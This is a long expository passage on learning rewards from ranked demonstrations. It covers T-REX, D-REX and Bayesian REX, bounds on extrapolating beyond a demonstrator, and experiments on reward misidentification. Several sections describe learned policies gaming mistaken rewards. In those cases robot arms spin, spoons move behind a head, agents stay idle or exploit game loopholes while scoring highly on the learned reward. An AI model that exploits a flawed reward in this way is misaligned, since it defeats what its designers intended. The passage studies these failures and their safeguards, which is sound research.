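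The policy never outperformed its supervisor, and the method is not designed to make it do so. Every comparison favors the supervisor's own action, which Cai and colleagues assume is the best one. Their main theorem bounds how far the policy's performance can fall below the supervisor's, based on the wrong labels, the states the comparisons miss and the remaining training error. Like the bounds for behavior cloning, it gives no reason to expect the policy to outperform the supervisor.

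## What has to be true for the extrapolation to hold?

Cai and colleagues' theorem limits how far a policy can fall below its supervisor. A policy meant to beat its demonstrator needs a guarantee that it will do better, and Brown and colleagues prove one in the D-REX paper. Their result applies to any method that learns a reward and then optimizes a policy for it, whether or not the reward came from a ranking.

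### How accurate must the learned reward be?

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network's second-to-last layer. The true reward of a state s is its learned reward plus an error ε(s). The learned policy is then certain to beat the average demonstration if

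J(π\*) - J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 - γ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- J(π\*) is the expected true return of the optimal policy, and J(D) is the average true return of the demonstrations. The left side is therefore the demonstrator's shortfall.
- ε_Φ measures how differently the optimal policy and the learned policy behave. It is the largest gap between them in the expected discounted total of any one feature.
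- ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error, in either direction, in any state.
- γ is the discount factor.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the largest error is 0.05. The last term is then 2 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 10, so the demonstrator must fall short of the optimum by more than 10 even if ε_Φ is zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the guarantee holds only if the shortfall is more than a tenth of that. With a largest error of 0.5, the shortfall would have to exceed 100, which is impossible, so the guarantee cannot apply. Guessing a reward of 0.5 for every state would already give an error of at most 0.5.

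The proof splits the learned policy's loss, compared with the optimal policy, into two parts. The first is the difference between the two policies' returns under the learned reward, which is at most ε_Φ. The second comes from errors in the learned reward. In the worst case, every state the optimal policy visits is better than its learned reward by ‖ε‖∞, and every state the learned policy visits is worse by the same amount. Over an infinite discounted run, these errors add up to 2‖ε‖∞/(1 - γ). If the two parts total less than the demonstrator's shortfall, the learned policy outperforms the demonstrator. The same proof works for the best demonstration if its return replaces the average return.

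The condition is demanding because ‖ε‖∞ covers every state, including states that no demonstration reached. A learned reward can be accurate throughout the demonstrations and still violate the condition because it is wrong in one corner of the building. The ε_Φ term seems to make things worse, since it requires the learned policy to resemble the optimal one, which is close to what we wanted to prove.

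That second requirement is avoidable. The first part of the loss is the optimal policy's learned return minus the learned policy's. If reinforcement learning has found the best policy for the learned reward, this difference can't be positive, even if the two policies behave very differently. One can therefore replace ε_Φ with the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the highest possible learned return. The learned reward must still be accurate in every state.

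Suppose the delivery robot's learned return for each of the five routes is within e of the true return. If the robot takes the route with the highest learned return, its true return is at most 2e below route A's. The average demonstration falls 5.17 short of route A, so the robot is guaranteed to beat it if e is below 2.58. The best demonstration falls 3.5 short, so the robot is guaranteed to beat it only if e is below 1.75.

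A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet. This fits the Atari experiments, where the demonstrators played poorly and T-REX usually beat them. But the theorem doesn't explain those results, because checking its condition requires the true reward and the optimal policy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A policy can outperform the demonstrator even with a very inaccurate learned reward if the errors are in states the policy never visits, or if they are about the same everywhere.

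Brown and colleagues point out that the theorem requires the learner and the demonstrator to share only a set of states, so their bodies can differ. A robot with faster motors than the demonstrator's machine could use that speed to outperform the demonstrator.

The worst error also matters in later work on language models. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves an upper bound on the resulting loss that grows with the learned reward's largest error.

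*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) analyzes a way around this for one-step decisions, in which a "pessimistic" policy maximizes its learned reward minus a penalty. The penalty increases with C(π), a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the policy π. Because the pessimistic policy maximizes this penalized score, it scores at least as high as the optimal policy. Its loss therefore depends on how wrong the learned reward is about the optimal policy and on the optimal policy's penalty. Greatly overestimating another policy's reward does no harm if that policy's penalty is large enough.

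Pessimism is less helpful when the demonstrator is mediocre. The data then don't cover the optimal policy, so that policy's penalty is likely to be large. Pessimism helps a learner find the best behavior its data cover, but it also discourages going beyond the data, which T-REX depends on.

### How much can a ranking rule out?

In Proposition 2, Brown and colleagues prove that a ranking of all policies narrows down the possible reward weights at least as much as knowing the optimal policy does, because the ranking places the optimal policy above every other.

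When the demonstrations are poor, the learner's ranking doesn't include the optimal policy. The delivery robot example shows how much this matters. As before, only the direction of the two weights counts, so the possible directions initially span all 360 degrees.

| What the learner knows | Directions still possible |
|---|---|
| The ranking of the three demonstrations | 162° |
| That route A is the best of the five routes | 133° |
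| The ranking of all five routes | 90° |

(The last row doesn't use the tie between route B and the first demonstration.) The full ranking leaves fewer possible directions than knowing that A is best, as Proposition 2 requires. The ranking of the demonstrations leaves more, but the proposition doesn't apply to that case.

Corollary 1, the formula by which seven random comparisons remove 99% of the wrong weights, relies on each comparison halving the weights that remain. The first random comparison removes half of the possible weights on average. But the surviving weights tend to be close to the true ones, and weights that are close together disagree about few pairs, so later random comparisons tend to remove less than half.

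With two weights, the true rate is easy to calculate. A comparison in a uniformly random direction eliminates a wrong direction with probability α/180, where α is its angle from the true one in degrees. A comparison always eliminates the opposite direction but leaves one that is 9 degrees off 95% of the time. Averaged over all directions, k comparisons leave a share of 1/(k + 1), so seven comparisons leave 12.5% of the circle, and getting down to 1% takes 99. The proof of the corollary gets a much faster rate because it assumes that comparisons eliminate all wrong weights equally often, and that this stays true of the weights that remain.

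Three random comparisons would leave 25% of the circle on average, while the delivery robot's three correlated comparisons left 45%. Brown and colleagues suggest noise injection as a practical way to get more varied attempts to rank.

If the learner can choose what to ask, it can halve the remaining directions with each question. It picks a comparison whose boundary runs through the middle of them, so either answer removes half, and seven such questions would leave less than 3 degrees. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) recommends methods of this kind to keep the number of questions manageable. A fixed set of recordings gives the learner little choice over what to ask.

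### A mistaken reward that fits the whole ranking

Among the remaining 162 degrees are some rewards that would send the robot the wrong way. Take a reward of 0.6 per delivery and 0.4 per collision:

| Route | Deliveries | Collisions | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | -2 |
| Second demonstration | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Third demonstration | 6 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
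| Route A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Route B | 8 | 12 | 9.6 | -2 |

Like the earlier reward of 1 per delivery and 0.5 per collision, this one fits the whole ranking but sends the robot down route B. The ranking doesn't reveal the wrong sign on collisions because the operator's attempts with more deliveries also had fewer collisions, and the reward for deliveries outweighs the collision term.

The mistaken weights can reach a low training loss, so the loss would not reveal the problem. Their T-REX loss is 1.15, compared with 0.36 for the true weights, but multiplying the mistaken weights by ten lowers their loss to 0.02 without changing the robot's choice. Among weights of equal size, however, those with the correct signs have a lower loss. If training continues until the weights are very large, their direction approaches 1 per delivery to -0.5 per collision, which makes the robot choose route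 A. A learner with only these two features would therefore probably succeed. But a neural network can fit the ranking in far more ways, and minimizing the loss does not guarantee that the one it finds is harmless.

One more comparison solves the problem. Suppose the operator makes another attempt with 6 deliveries and 6 collisions, and a judge prefers the third demonstration, which had 6 deliveries and 3 collisions. The deliveries cancel, which leaves 3w₂ > 6w₂, where w₂ is the reward per collision, so w₂ must be negative. This rules out the mistaken reward, which gives the new attempt 6.0 and the third demonstration 4.8. In total, the comparison removes 45 of the 162 degrees, including every direction in which route B beats route A.

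Route A is now the best of the five routes under every remaining reward, but in 27 of the remaining 117 degrees, deliveries have a negative weight and a robot that stands still all day scores higher than route A. A judgment that the third demonstration was better than standing still would remove those 27 degrees too. The recordings of inactivity that Brown and colleagues added to D-REX's Atari data serve the same purpose.

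Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a way to measure how much a missing comparison matters. They treat each comparison as a constraint and keep every reward that satisfies all the constraints. Most existing methods pick one of these rewards and optimize it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli object that the choice is arbitrary, that the true loss may be very large, and that these methods don't estimate it. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the remaining rewards, and they call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback.

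Suppose the robot must commit to one of the five routes, and scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. With only the ranking of the demonstrations, route A could return up to 7.1 less than the best route, and route B up to 12.2 less. Route A has the smallest worst-case loss, so minimizing that loss selects it without requiring the sign of the reward for collisions. A possible loss of 7.1 is still large, since it equals route A's return under the true weights at this scale. Adding the comparison with 6 deliveries and 6 collisions reduces this possible loss to zero.

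This calculation is easy for the delivery robot because it has only two weights and five routes. For larger problems, whether anyone can compute the cautious choice efficiently depends on the feedback and the task. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles the narrower question of how strongly someone with the unknown reward would prefer one given policy to another.

A learner can also seek the missing comparison after optimizing a policy, by asking a judge to compare that policy with a trusted one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a bound on the total loss of such a procedure when returns are linear in known features.

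### What could unlimited comparisons reveal?

Some uncertainty about the reward would remain even if judges compared every possible pair of attempts many times. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterize this uncertainty for several kinds of data by describing which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. Such a change is harmless if it also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

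Their results depend on how the judges make mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, majorities of 82% for the delivery robot's third demonstration over the second and 88% for the second over the first imply leads of 1.5 and 2. This gives two equations:

2w₁ - w₂ = 1.5 and 2w₁ - 2w₂ = 2

The only solution is the true weights, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = -0.5. The mistaken weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have produced majorities of 69% and 60%. A wrong guess about β would change the solution's scale but not its direction.

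A judge who never makes mistakes gives less information. Both results would be 100%, which only repeats the ranking the robot started with, so 162 degrees would remain possible. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise determine the reward more precisely than comparisons without noise, because they show how much better one attempt is, not just which is better. For complete attempts, the only ambiguity left concerns transitions the robot can never reach and bonuses it gains on entering a state and gives back on leaving, neither of which affects the optimal policies.

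Without noise, the order of the attempts is enough for planning when actions have predictable results, because the best attempt is at the top of the list. It can fail when results depend on chance. The shortcut past the loading dock returns 4 one time in ten and -2 otherwise, while the main corridor always returns 1. A reliable judge ranks the lucky run first, the corridor second and the unlucky run last. The shortcut averages -1.4, so the corridor is the better choice. If the lucky run were worth 40, the order would be the same, but the shortcut would average 2.2 and be the better choice. Reliable comparisons between single runs can't distinguish these two cases, no matter how many are made.

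Asking the judge to choose between gambles would settle it. If the options are the corridor and the shortcut, with the shortcut's odds stated, the judge's choice depends on how much better the lucky run is. Skalse and colleagues show that enough choices between such gambles determine the reward, except for its scale and the harmless changes.

T-REX's main rankings are reliable because they came from true scores, and each pair of demonstrations has only one label, so the rankings don't directly show how much better one demonstration is than another. Comparisons between snippets of equal length also can't detect a constant added to the learned reward of every state, because two 50-step snippets gain equally. But in a game that can end early, this constant determines whether a longer game is worth more or less. T-REX's rewards are positive, which favors longer games.

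*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested a remedy for this problem by adding 50 artificial comparisons to each dataset to fix the constant. This led more often to rewards that produced near-optimal behavior. The strongest theorem of Skalse and colleagues avoids the problem because its comparisons include snippets of different lengths, even a single step against an empty snippet.

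A learned reward may also have to work in a changed environment, like the building after its renovation. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, demonstrations place essentially no constraint on the reward wherever the results of actions have changed. Comparisons of snippets do better in theory, because they can determine the reward of every transition that was possible in the old building, but they can't determine the reward for going through a door added in the renovation.

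These results assume unlimited data and judges who behave exactly as the model describes. Their dependence on the noise is a weakness. If judges make more mistakes when they are tired or the pairs are hard to see, the formula no longer converts the size of a majority into the correct lead, and the two equations for the delivery robot give the wrong weights.

### Four assumptions about the demonstrations and the learner

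Real rankings are finite, and the attempts in them come from a demonstrator who is not very good, so whether the learned reward extrapolates depends on facts about the task that we can't confirm from the ranking.

**The learner's features must capture what matters.** If the robot's sensors don't register collisions, a reward based on deliveries alone will rank all three demonstrations correctly, but it will also rank route B above the third demonstration. More comparisons can't correct a reward that can't represent the difference. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that relatively few comparisons can in principle be enough to generalize to all trajectories, but only if the true reward is a linear combination of the learner's features. The comparisons in that study also record how strongly the judge prefers one trajectory,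 as in the two equations above.

**The qualities that separate bad attempts from mediocre ones must also separate good attempts from the best.** Suppose the operator's attempts improved because the robot drove faster each time. A reward for speed would explain the ranking, and following it would help the robot up to a point, but beyond that the robot would hit people. No attempt in the data was fast enough to show where the benefit ends, so the learner has to assume that the trend continues.

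Methods that don't use rankings also need tasks that happen to suit them. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combines imitation with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, and acknowledges that its gains over the demonstrator come partly from tasks where the true reward happens to favor seeking novelty.

**The ranked attempts differ in enough ways.** The delivery robot needed two attempts with equal deliveries and different collisions. It also matters which attempts the judge compares. Kim and colleagues use a small example to prove that a ranking-based learner can keep a fixed error. Only the first of three actions is truly worth anything. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two almost always take the second, and one always takes the third. The learner finds out only that each of the other demonstrators beats the one who takes the third action.

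Two of the three comparisons favor demonstrators who mostly take the second action. If rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, the best fit puts the whole reward on the second action, even though the data include a perfect demonstrator. The example leaves out the comparison between the perfect demonstrator and the other two. Including it would move the whole reward to the first action, so the example shows a problem with incomplete rankings more than with rankings in general. T-REX normally trains on pairs from the whole ranking. Still, Kim and colleagues are right that the existing theory for rankings guarantees improvement on the demonstrator, but not recovery of a reward under which the optimal policy is best.

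**The optimizer can find the better behavior.** An accurate reward for route A doesn't help if reinforcement learning never finds the route, which may be why policies failed in the maze-like Atari games. But when the reward is wrong, better optimization can make the policy worse. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a robot that has found route A but not route B will choose route A and seem to have extrapolated well. If a longer search finds route B, the robot will switch to it, and the true return will fall from 5 to -2 while the learned return rises from 6.0 to 9.6.

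Testing the reward on new comparisons may not reveal that danger. Suppose one in a hundred test attempts resembles route B and the rest resemble the three demonstrations. Only about 2% of random pairs then include an attempt like route B, so the mistaken reward can still rank the other 98% correctly. But the policy optimized for that reward takes route B every time. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap with a simulated robot arm. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward.

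## How does the extrapolation go wrong, and what guards against it?

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, but its learned rewards predicted the true score poorly in Pong, Hero and Q*bert. Policies trained on those rewards scored from zero in Hero to 40 times the best demonstration's score in Q*bert.

### Pong, Hero and Q*bert

All 12 Pong demonstrations were losses, the narrowest by 6 points. According to Brown and colleagues, the learned reward overfitted to these games and favored long ones that neither side clearly won. The demonstrations probably contributed to this mistake, because a weak player who returns more balls loses more slowly, so the longer losing games tend to be the better ones. No demonstration showed a strong player winning quickly. The final policy lost by 2 points on average.

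In Hero, the player has to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies in a maze. Brown and colleagues attribute the score of zero to the game's complexity and to a reward that probably extrapolated poorly. The reward still made some sense, since the screen with the lowest predicted reward showed a bomb killing the player who set it off, with the wall still standing.

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid while a snake called Coily gives chase. T-REX's policy found a repeatable way to score by luring Coily into jumping off the edge, which no demonstration had done. D-REX's policy scored over 22,000 by exploiting what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole that gives nearly infinite points. (They don't say whether it is the same trick.)

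These exploits count as excellent play because the true reward was the game's score, but they are weak evidence that either method inferred what the demonstrator wanted. A constant reward alone led to over 17,000 points in this game. T-REX also scored twice as much with the crowd workers' labels, about a quarter of which were wrong, as with the true ranking. If the score depended mainly on the quality of the learned reward, we would expect the true ranking to lead to the higher score.

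A single game like this can also dominate an average. Brown and colleagues report that D-REX scored an average of 39% more than the best demonstration across the Atari games other than Q*bert. Including Q*bert would raise that average to about 400%.

### Accurate on the test, wrong in use

Tien and colleagues studied this kind of failure systematically, using simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They took a fully trained policy, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 attempts. Comparing every pair by true reward gave 52,326 error-free comparisons. They tested the reward learned from these comparisons on 1,770 pairs from 60 separate attempts and trained policies on that reward.

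| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The bad policies collected more of the learned reward than policies trained on the true reward, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward had a learned return of 45.0, while the much better policy trained on the true reward had 3.4. The same was true in the other two tasks. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases like this, where the learned reward has a low test error but produces bad behavior when a policy optimizes it.

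These tasks were easier than T-REX's in one respect. The data included runs by the fully trained policy, so the learned reward didn't have to extrapolate to behavior better than any in the data. Even so, it gave strange behavior a higher score than those runs.

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded attempts. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimeters, with negative values behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for distance in either direction, which we can simplify to -|x|. The learned reward was closer to -x. At 20 cm in front of the mouth, both give -20. At 10 cm behind it, the true reward is -10 but the learned one is +10, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. Comparisons between attempts that stay in front can't distinguish the two formulas. The policy moved the spoon toward the head and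 even behind it.

In the Reacher task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, faster joint movement went with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. A weight of 0.01 adds at most 0.05 to the reward at speeds up to 5, which hardly affects any comparison, but at a speed of 100 it adds 1 at every step. The reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but it ranked a folded arm that spun above both.

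In the Itch Scratching task, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. The learned reward gave too much weight to the movement of two joints and treated signed distance as distance.

More comparisons helped substantially in only one task. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the average true return fell from -13.3 to -42.7 even though test accuracy rose.

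The learned reward was better on HalfCheetah, the robot on which T-REX had its clearest success. With the two larger datasets, it scored the good policy at least about as high as the learned policy, and with the largest it scored the good policy much higher. Tien and colleagues attribute the poor final policy in that case to reinforcement learning. They think the reward was better because the task is simple, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. T-REX's success on HalfCheetah may therefore not carry over to tasks where the reward combines several things.

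### What makes the mistake more likely?

Tien and colleagues changed one condition at a time, starting with the number of distractors, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. Joint angles and speeds are distractors in Reacher, and the policy improved almost linearly as the researchers removed them. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding because the misused input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, does affect the true reward.

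Mistakes in the comparisons also made the policies much worse, even though the simulated judge, which followed the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, mislabeled fewer than 3% of pairs and test accuracy stayed high. Adding more comparisons with the same share of mistakes appeared to make the policies worse still. Averaging out random mistakes only helps the learner find the right order of the attempts in its data, and the policy's behavior also depends on how the reward scores states outside those attempts.

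Comparing the learned rewards directly with the true reward supports this explanation. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, ignoring differences that can't change the best policy. In Feeding, on the states used for reward learning, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the one learned from perfect labels (0.165). On the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning, the reward from noisy labels was farther from the true reward (0.164 compared with 0.130). A test on the reward-learning states, where a user could run one, would therefore have favored the reward that was less accurate during reinforcement learning.

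In Feeding, hiding the food from the reward network cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward network needed this information.

(The 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% for Feeding in the main results, although the reward network could observe everything relevant in both cases. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A larger network might account for it, because Feeding with the largest dataset was the one case where performance rose steadily with network size.)

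Elsewhere, larger networks did not reliably help, and with only 780 comparisons they were harmful. A larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training states (EPIC distance 0.210 versus 0.233), but farther from it on the states that policies reached (0.707 versus 0.598).

In the Itch Scratching task, more data, larger networks, perfect labels and removing distractors all failed to produce a successful policy. Scratching requires the right contact, movement and force together, and the network's inputs already included the measurements needed to detect that combination. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch, and supplying such an input requires knowing what matters in the task.

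All the labels came from the true reward or simulated judges, so the experiments don't show how often this happens when people provide the labels. But they show that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not a sufficient safety check.

### Keeping many rewards instead of one

Bayesian REX, the variant of T-REX described earlier, samples many sets of weights w for the network's last layer instead of settling on one. The sampling works as follows:

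1. Start with random weights and propose a small change to them.
2. Calculate how probable the ranking is under the old and new weights, using the Bradley-Terry model.
3. If the new weights make the ranking more probable, accept them. Otherwise, accept them with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. Repeat 200,000 times, recording the current weights at regular intervals.

Weights that explain the ranking well appear more often in this sample. To evaluate a policy, the method runs it 100 times and averages each feature's total over those runs to get Φ. The policy's return under weights w is w · Φ, so the same runs can be used to calculate its return under every sampled reward. The ordinary estimate is the average of these returns, and the pessimistic score is their 5th percentile.

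In the delivery robot example, pessimism steers the robot away from collisions but can also stop it from moving. Suppose all the reward directions that fit the ranking of the three demonstrations are equally likely, with weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Route A then has an average return of 5.7 and a pessimistic score of -3.2. Route B, which has many collisions, has an average return of -0.4 and a pessimistic score of -13.9. Standing still returns 0 under every reward, so a robot that maximizes the pessimistic score won't move. If a judge adds that the third demonstration was better than standing still, route A's pessimistic score rises to 5.3 and the robot takes it.

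Brown and colleagues found similar effects in Atari games. They evaluated policies saved at several stages of training on the true reward, and one policy that did nothing. As in the D-REX study, doing nothing can prolong some games, in this case until the emulator stops them after about 100,000 steps.

| Game | Policy | Average estimate | Pessimistic score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of the training stages | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
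| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | -1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best of the training stages | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on a learned reward | 98.2 | -370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Best of the training stages | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the pessimistic score revealed that the inactive policy was poor, although the average estimate had ranked it first. In Breakout, it gave the best policy the worst rating. Choosing by this score would have meant taking a policy that scored 41 points in the game over one that scored 401. Brown and colleagues suggest that this happened because no demonstration had reached the upper layers of bricks, so the ranking left open the possibility that only the lower ones should be hit. They then added a recording of the best policy, ranked above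 all the demonstrations, and one of the inactive policy, ranked below them. This raised the best policy's pessimistic score to 289.1 and lowered the inactive policy's to -13.5.

In Seaquest, the pessimistic score did not reveal the problem. It used the 5th percentile over the sampled rewards, and at least 95% of them wrongly rewarded inactivity. Adding one ranked recording of the inactive policy corrected this too. But the researchers knew to test inactivity, and a user may not anticipate the exploit a policy will find.

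Game length also distorted the method's scores in Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier without shooting received a higher pessimistic score than one who shot some of the aliens but died sooner. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three best players ranked highest.

Brown and colleagues used the pessimistic score only to check finished policies. For training, they used either the average of the sampled rewards or the most probable one, and both kinds of policy beat the best demonstration in all five games. This avoids the drawbacks of pessimism during training but provides no protection against exploits until afterwards. They caution that the bounds depend on good features, thorough sampling and accurate comparisons. For example, if no feature registers collisions, none of the sampled rewards can penalize them.

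### Ensembles of reward networks

A simpler way to get several rewards is to train multiple networks with different starting weights and on different snippets. T-REX's robot experiments used the average of five networks' rewards. Averaging can cancel out errors peculiar to one network, but it does not penalize a policy when the networks give it different rewards.

The Bayesian REX paper also tested five T-REX networks on the Atari policies. Their average estimate put the inactive policy last in all five games, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had overestimated it. Their pessimistic score was less useful. In Beam Rider, it was highest for a policy that scored 775 points and much lower for one that scored 5,737, because the networks disagreed more about the better policy. In Breakout, even the average estimate put policies that scored about 400 points below one that scored about 2.

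Ensembles don't guarantee a good policy either. Policies trained on the ensemble's reward beat the best demonstration in four of the games but scored zero in Seaquest. Dropout, a substitute that takes less computation, randomly switches off parts of one network. Policies trained with it beat the best demonstration in only three games and also scored zero in Seaquest. Dropout also gave the inactive policy the highest pessimistic score in both Breakout and Seaquest.

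Like Bayesian REX, an ensemble can detect uncertainty only where its members disagree. For example, if the robot approaches from the front in every Feeding demonstration, every network may learn the signed distance.

### Keeping the policy close to its data

If a learned reward is reliable only near the behavior it was trained on, an obvious precaution is to keep the policy there. One can subtract a penalty from the learned return:

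E[R(τ)] - λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is a reference policy, such as a clone of the demonstrator, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. By a standard result, a policy that can choose freely among trajectories does best by taking each trajectory τ with probability proportional to π₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)/λ). A smaller λ moves the policy farther from the reference.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy takes each of the three demonstrated routes 32% of the time, route A 3% of the time and route B 1% of the time. The table shows the robot's average true return when it optimizes either the true reward or the mistaken reward, which gives 0.6 per delivery and 0.4 per collision.

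| Penalty strength λ | With the mistaken reward | With the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large (no change) | -0.03 | -0.03 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 1.32 |
| 1 | -0.88 | 3.89 |
| Close to 0 | -2 | 5 |

The middle column is an example of over-optimization. A little optimization of the mistaken reward raises the true return, because it makes the third demonstration and route A more likely. Further optimization lowers the true return by sending the robot down route B, as in the previous section.

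A penalty of 2.5 protects the robot from the mistaken reward. But if the reward were correct, the same penalty would hold the robot to 1.32, below the best demonstration's 1.5. The robot can't tell from the learned reward whether that reward is correct, so it has to accept a smaller possible improvement in return for protection.

The precaution is also harder to apply than it looks from the table, because a learner usually has to estimate the divergence. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the data used for reward learning from the policy's behavior, and used its output as the penalty. They tried four strengths, from 0.01 to 10. None fixed the problem, and performance got worse. They suggest that the policy exploited the classifier's errors as well as the reward's, because the classifier stayed fixed while the policy changed. They still expect that another form of penalty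 could work.

### Choosing better comparisons

A new comparison can remove a mistaken reward without constraining the policy, as the extra recordings did in Breakout and Seaquest. Tien and colleagues tested whether repeated comparisons would remove such mistakes automatically. In each round, they recorded ten attempts by the trained policy, compared them with each other and with the earlier data, and updated the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was very low but the policy still performed poorly.

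This result is hard to reconcile with the study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which new labels corrected the reward during training. Tien and colleagues describe their test as preliminary and don't explain why it failed. It may have failed because a policy can move from one exploit to another as fast as the comparisons rule them out. Judging the policy's own attempts isn't guaranteed to work, and it requires a judge throughout training.

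Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, instead tried to make better use of a fixed set of recordings. (This is not the Chen who developed SSRR.) They built six small grid-world tasks with misleading clues. In one, the robot carries a glass of water that ripples when the robot moves. Successful robots stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but a robot can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

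The IMPEC method keeps a sorted list of attempts. It picks the attempt whose position in the list would most reduce the reward network's uncertainty, and a judge answers a few questions to determine where that attempt belongs. The method can then infer how it compares with every other attempt on the list.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks. In one task, which involved avoiding lava, it averaged 17.7 compared with 8.7. The evidence is only moderate, because each average comes from five runs and only one of the six differences would be significant at the usual 5% level. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method failed six times (p = 0.082).

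Chen and colleagues also gave the ordinary method more data on one task, where it became as consistent as IMPEC only with 1,500 comparisons. They describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but IMPEC had used 300 questions in total, 150 of them for sorting, so it needed about a fifth as many human answers.

IMPEC doesn't limit how far a policy can improve, but it may be sensitive to judges' mistakes. One wrong answer can misplace an attempt in the ranking, and every comparison inferred from its position may then be wrong. Chen and colleagues kept such mistakes rare in their experiments. Their recordings also included expert runs, so the results show that carefully chosen questions can help a learner avoid misleading clues, but not that they help it surpass a mediocre demonstrator. And if every successful recording ends with calm water at the goal and no recording shows calm water elsewhere,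 no set of questions about those recordings can show the learner whether reaching the goal or finding calm water is what matters.

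## Do the gains carry over to physical robots?

T-REX's Atari policies trained for 50 million frames per game, and their mistakes had no consequences. A physical robot has to train in real time and can break things. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm for 10,000 steps, which took up to 45 minutes. At that pace, 50 million steps would take about five months, and someone would have to keep resetting the objects.

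Physical tasks also rarely come with a score. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboReward* that people usually have to label each attempt by hand or develop a reward formula through much trial and error. The simplest label is success or failure, but it yields few comparisons. If a robot succeeds once in 20 attempts, the labels rank only 19 of the 190 pairs of attempts and leave the rest tied.

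### Learning from recordings alone

A robot can avoid risky practice by learning only from recordings. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) assume that a developer has many recordings of effective behavior, some safer than others, and a small set known to be unsafe, such as recordings of cars running red lights. A recording of the delivery robot's route B would belong in the unsafe set because it has 12 collisions, despite its 8 deliveries.

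OSIL learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each action in each state. It fits these costs with the Bradley-Terry model, using total discounted cost in place of return and assuming that every unsafe recording has a higher total cost than any recording in the main set. OSIL then trains a policy by behavior cloning on the main set, with an added penalty for actions with high predicted long-term cost.

Some of the comparisons are wrong because the main set also contains dangerous runs. In one navigation task, OSIL still outperformed the other algorithms when a fifth of the "unsafe" recordings were ordinary.

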